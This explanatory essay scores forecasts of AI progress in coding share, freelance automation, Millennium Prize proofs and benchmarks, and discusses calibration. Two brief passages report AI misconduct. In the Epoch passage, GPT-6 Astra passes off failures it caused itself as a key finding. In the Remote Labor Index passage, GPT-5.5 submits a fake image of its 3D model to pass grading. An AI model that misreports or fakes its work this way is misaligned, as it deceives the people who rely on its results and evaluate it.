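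A year later, Anthropic had reached the figure by its own count. It reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. If Amodei meant Anthropic's code, his forecast came true about 18 months after he made it, or perhaps slightly sooner, since the company reported "more than 80%" for May.

That delay is typical, according to Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel. He scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well.

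There is less evidence about other companies. OpenAI reports that its coding agents log 3.1 workdays for every human workday (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself*). That would give the agents about three-quarters of all workdays (3.1 / 4.1), but workdays measure effort, not the share of code written. Mark Zuckerberg's forecast that AI would write most of the code for some of Meta's projects within 12 to 18 months can be graded only with figures for those projects. Amodei's forecast remains unproven for the world's code as a whole.

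### AI completing whole paid projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to directly testing how well AI can do remote work. Its organisers give AI agents complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

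According to The Decoder, the 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July 2026 results, adds that the median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

| Best result for each system | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus, the leader at the index's release in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
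| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The first published rate for Fable 5, 16.1%, covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. Even if the model had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, so the organisers may since have run the remaining projects.

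Some of the improvement came from how the agents were run. In the latest round, a second agent played a demanding client, inspected the work and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. The results are useful to businesses, which care about what the whole system can do, but they don't show how much the models themselves improved.

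Emad Mostaque forecast that by 2026 AI could probably do any on-screen job better than a person. That looks far too optimistic, given an agent that fails 84% of freelance projects. Models newer than Fable 5 are now available and may do better, but they would have to be enormously better for his forecast to come true before the year ends.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, using the standards it applies to people. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement.

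A score of 65% doesn't mean AI could take over 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

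These results may understate progress. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, the score on the remaining tasks can stay low while AI takes over more of the work.

### AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem

In 2026, AI solved, or substantially helped to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. In 2025, the median LEAP expert had given this a 20% chance of happening by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

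On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes him as saying he discovered it "working with Claude". The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from earlier ones. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

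According to MoveTheNeedle.news's summary of his account, Alpöge started with an easier area of mathematics, then steered the work towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. AI clearly gave substantial help, which is all LEAP's question required, though people could argue about whether it "solved" the problem.

A question about the prize itself would still be open. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the rules require that a solution appear in a refereed journal or similar outlet, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians broadly accept it. So a prize for the Riemann hypothesis is unlikely before the end of 2028.

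The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) that the proof has been "found and formally verified", but expects a long struggle before people understand it. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that it had not yet decided whether to award the prize and that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

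In September, OpenAI had already announced a solution to another of the seven problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes that problem as "apparently" settled. Whichever result counts as first, it came about four years before LEAP's earlier deadline.

### What would count as worthy of a Nobel Prize

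There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, although the Riemann hypothesis is at least as famous as most prizewinning discoveries. The science prizes cover physics, chemistry, and physiology or medicine, where a proof is rarely enough to win. A theory in physics normally needs support from observations, and a treatment has to work in patients.

Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the model solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Whether either solution deserves a prize depends on how much it matters to other physicists and, if it makes predictions about nature, whether experiments confirm them.

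Demis Hassabis estimated that AI would take three to five years to match Einstein's work on relativity. He also wanted it to invent hypotheses, such as "a new Riemann hypothesis", not just prove existing ones. Even the most famous proof of 2026 doesn't meet that standard, because Riemann supplied the conjecture.

OpenAI's forecast for discoveries was too cautious, at least in mathematics. The company expected only very small discoveries in 2026, but according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October.

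Pollsters could ask when AI will supply the central idea for a Nobel-worthy discovery, defined as a finding in a Nobel Prize science that experiments confirm and most specialists rank with recent prizewinning work. They could ask separately when the idea, its confirmation and the prize will come, since decades may pass between them.

### Score a probability

The **Brier score** measures how far a probability was from what happened. It uses 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't:

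Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, one who was certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps solve a Millennium problem by 2030 (LEAP's median expert) | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| The same event (an imaginary optimist) | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
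| The same event by 2040 (LEAP's median expert) | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| AI solves an important open problem in mathematics by December 2027 (Todd) | 7% | Yes | 0.86 |
| An OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium problem in 2025 (Aidan McLau) | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| AI writes 90% of code within six months (Amodei, using Redwood Research's guess at his probability) | 65% | No | 0.42 |

McLau's Brier score is better than the LEAP expert's 0.64, but this doesn't show that he is better at forecasting AI mathematics. Brier scores are comparable only when people answer the same questions, and McLau answered a different one with a much earlier deadline.

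Under this rule, honest forecasts score better in the long run. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening. Someone who says 20% will score 0.64 a fifth of the time and 0.04 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.16. Someone who says 80% will score better whenever the event happens, but will average 0.52, which is much worse.

### One surprise can't show whether forecasters are calibrated

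Forecasters are **calibrated** if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on. You can't check this with one event, because even when a calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them will happen.

The Riemann proof is still evidence about whose probability was better. A proof was four times as likely under a probability of 80% as under one of 20%, so a reader who had found the two numbers equally plausible beforehand should now favour 80% by four to one.

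The Navier–Stokes result and the hundreds of other solved problems don't count as hundreds of separate failures by the experts, because they have much the same cause, which is that AI became very good at mathematics. Suppose there was a 20% chance of this happening by 2030, and that ten famous problems would all be solved if it did and none otherwise. A forecaster who gave each problem a 20% chance would be perfectly calibrated, yet would see all ten solved one time in five. If the ten were independent, the chance of that would be about one in 10 million.

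Early scoring also makes cautious forecasters look worse than they are. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve as "yes" at any time, but it usually can't resolve as "no" until 2030 is over. Suppose experts give ten unrelated events a 20% chance each, and two happen by the end of 2026. If we score only those two, the average Brier score is 0.64. If the other eight never happen, the average for all ten will be 0.16, which is the score to expect if 20% was the right probability. So we shouldn't judge all of LEAP's forecasts for 2030 by the events that have already happened.

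### A median date isn't right or wrong

In December 2024, a later round of the AI Impacts survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium problem. Todd gives the median answer as about 2054. Being 28 years off doesn't by itself show that the forecast was bad, because a median of 2054 also gives a 50% chance of an earlier date. For a calibrated forecaster, half of all milestones should arrive before their median dates.

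How surprised the researchers should be depends on the probability they gave to 2026 or earlier. Someone who gave 15% should be mildly surprised, while someone who gave 0.1% should suspect they misunderstood the technology, even though both could have a median of 2054.

If the LEAP experts spread their 20% evenly over the roughly five years from the survey to the end of 2030, they put only about a quarter of it, or 5 percentage points, before the end of November 2026, so they would have been considerably more surprised than the 20% suggests. But they may have put more or less of the probability in the later years.

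The same applies to forecasts that seem to be coming true on time. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new one, and, without help, download a large language model and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose).

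AI can very probably do the last of these already. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, includes fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model. Epoch AI reports that by the end of 2025 the best average AI score on the benchmark was 1.13, where 1 is the score of human experts, although the test used only five of the seven problems. AI's progress on software tasks makes the payment site plausible too, but to grade that forecast properly, someone would have to commission a site and check that it handles money safely. Grading the song forecast would require a blind listening test.

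Even if all three are possible now, that doesn't prove the researchers were too pessimistic, because they gave each at least even odds of arriving by 2028. A larger set of milestones would be better evidence. If 36 of 40 unrelated milestones arrived before their median dates, that would be strong evidence that the dates were too late.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A forecast of a number on a fixed date is easier to score. The AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, collected such forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Most came through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was far more bullish than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the outcomes.

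| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
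| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most benchmarks, but revenue was nearly twice what they expected. This was partly because the survey's starting figure for OpenAI's revenue was out of date, from August 2024. But many respondents also assumed revenue would grow two to three times a year, and it grew 4.8 times. Even with the up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion, they would have predicted at most $19.2 billion.

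They also gave probabilities that AI would reach higher risk levels in OpenAI's safety framework. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three happened, so the Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to all three. But these are only three events, and general improvement in AI models contributed to all of them.

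People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. So you can't judge whose long-term date to trust by how well they forecast next year's benchmarks. Someone may predict benchmark scores well and still overestimate how well those scores measure progress towards human-level AI.

### LEAP's forecasts and the METR task length

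LEAP members who forecast FrontierMath a few months later did worse. In August 2025, Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel, predicted that the best score would be 32% by the end of 2026. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's newsletter readers had predicted 40% for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right.

This result shows that a group can be unrepresentative of experts and still be more accurate, if the views that set it apart happen to be correct. But it is only one benchmark, so it doesn't show that newsletter volunteers are better than a recruited panel in general.

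Todd found the same kind of error in other forecasts. He predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast of LEAP's experts. AI reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July.

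He blames two mistakes for his own low forecasts. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI would keep improving at the faster pace it had reached since 2024 or return to the earlier one, and he often chose a number halfway between what the two paces implied. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

LEAP's panel forecast METR's task length later, in April and May 2026, so it had more recent evidence. Its members predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours.

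On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That beat the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year. In October, Todd thought his forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year was on track. If he's right, the panel's medians were much too low.

The experts' forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. A small difference in the assumed pace soon produces a large error. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a doubling about every 170 days on tasks like METR's, which would have given about 4.2 hours by the end of 2026.

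### Why two scorings reached opposite conclusions

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI. But jessicata graded eleven predictions about 2025, and at least eight overestimated what AI would do or how well it would score. One person predicted that AI would reach 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, and jessicata gives the actual figure as 37.2%.

Both conclusions can be true because jessicata and Todd scored different people's forecasts. jessicata collected striking public predictions, and notes that people who make such predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Todd mostly used surveys and panels, where people with ordinary expectations answer the same questions as enthusiasts. Many of his comparisons are also about benchmarks and revenue, which rose unusually fast.

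*AI 2027* was too fast overall but much too slow on revenue, so how well it did depends on the measure. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions had been about 65% as fast as it described. A July update raised this to about 75%, and at that pace a year of the scenario takes about 16 months. But the scenario put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion, according to Todd.

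The two lead authors graded their own work, and the score depended on how they averaged the results. The February score was 65% when averaged over categories and 75% when averaged over individual predictions. They published both figures but preferred the lower one.

### Whether the milestones arrived together

People at The Curve predicted that many milestones would arrive close together, but nobody published enough of their answers to check each prediction against what has happened. We can still check whether AI has advanced at the same pace in coding, remote work and discovery.

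The milestones in code and mathematics arrived close together. AI was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code by September 2026, and the two results on Millennium Prize problems came in September and November. Progress on remote work has been slower. In July the best agent completed about a sixth of freelance projects, and in November no model met Epoch AI's employee standard. AI also hasn't yet made a confirmed, prize-worthy discovery in the natural sciences.

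AI seems to have helped solve a Millennium problem before it could do eight-hour software tasks at 80% success, the reverse of the order LEAP's experts expected. Going by Todd's assessment in October, AI was probably still short of eight hours when the Riemann proof appeared. The experts' median for the software milestone was 2030. They put the chance of AI helping to solve a Millennium problem at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and a straight line between those figures reaches 50% in 2037 or 2038.

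This counts against anyone who assumed that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would already be able to do ordinary office work. It doesn't refute people who expect everything to follow quickly once AI automates AI research, because that hasn't fully happened yet.

### Tasks with checkable answers and open-ended work

In the forecasts scored so far, people seem to have underestimated AI on tasks with checkable answers and overestimated it on open-ended work, though the evidence is mixed.

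| Forecast | Forecasters | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench and OSWorld, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | Slightly too high |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd and most of LEAP | Much too low |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists with, end of 2025 | Most of LEAP | Too low (4%, against 5.7%) |
| AI better than people at any job on a screen, 2026 | Mostaque | Much too high |
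| The agent Manus replaces half of white-collar jobs within six months | An AI commentator on X | Much too high |

The worst overestimates of open-ended work came from individuals making bold public claims, while most of the underestimates came from groups answering surveys, so the pattern could reflect who made the forecasts as much as the kind of task. LEAP members forecast both kinds of outcome and underestimated both, but they underestimated progress in mathematics by far more than AI's use at work.

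There are good reasons to expect some difference, though. Developers can train a model on millions of problems if a computer can mark the answers. Lean checked the Riemann proof without any mathematician having to understand it. But when the Remote Labor Index's organisers tried using AI to grade freelance work, the AI grader overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of its model, and a grader could detect the fake only by opening the file and inspecting the shape.

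The same forecasters need to give probabilities for both kinds of task, with a clear test for each, to show whether people misjudge the two differently. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, has done this for parts of his own job. He counts a task as complete only if he would want to use the result. One task is moving an article from Google Docs to two websites. An AI agent he tested on it messed up the footnotes. He gave a 10% chance that AI could do the whole task by the end of 2026, even very slowly, and 50% by the middle of 2028.
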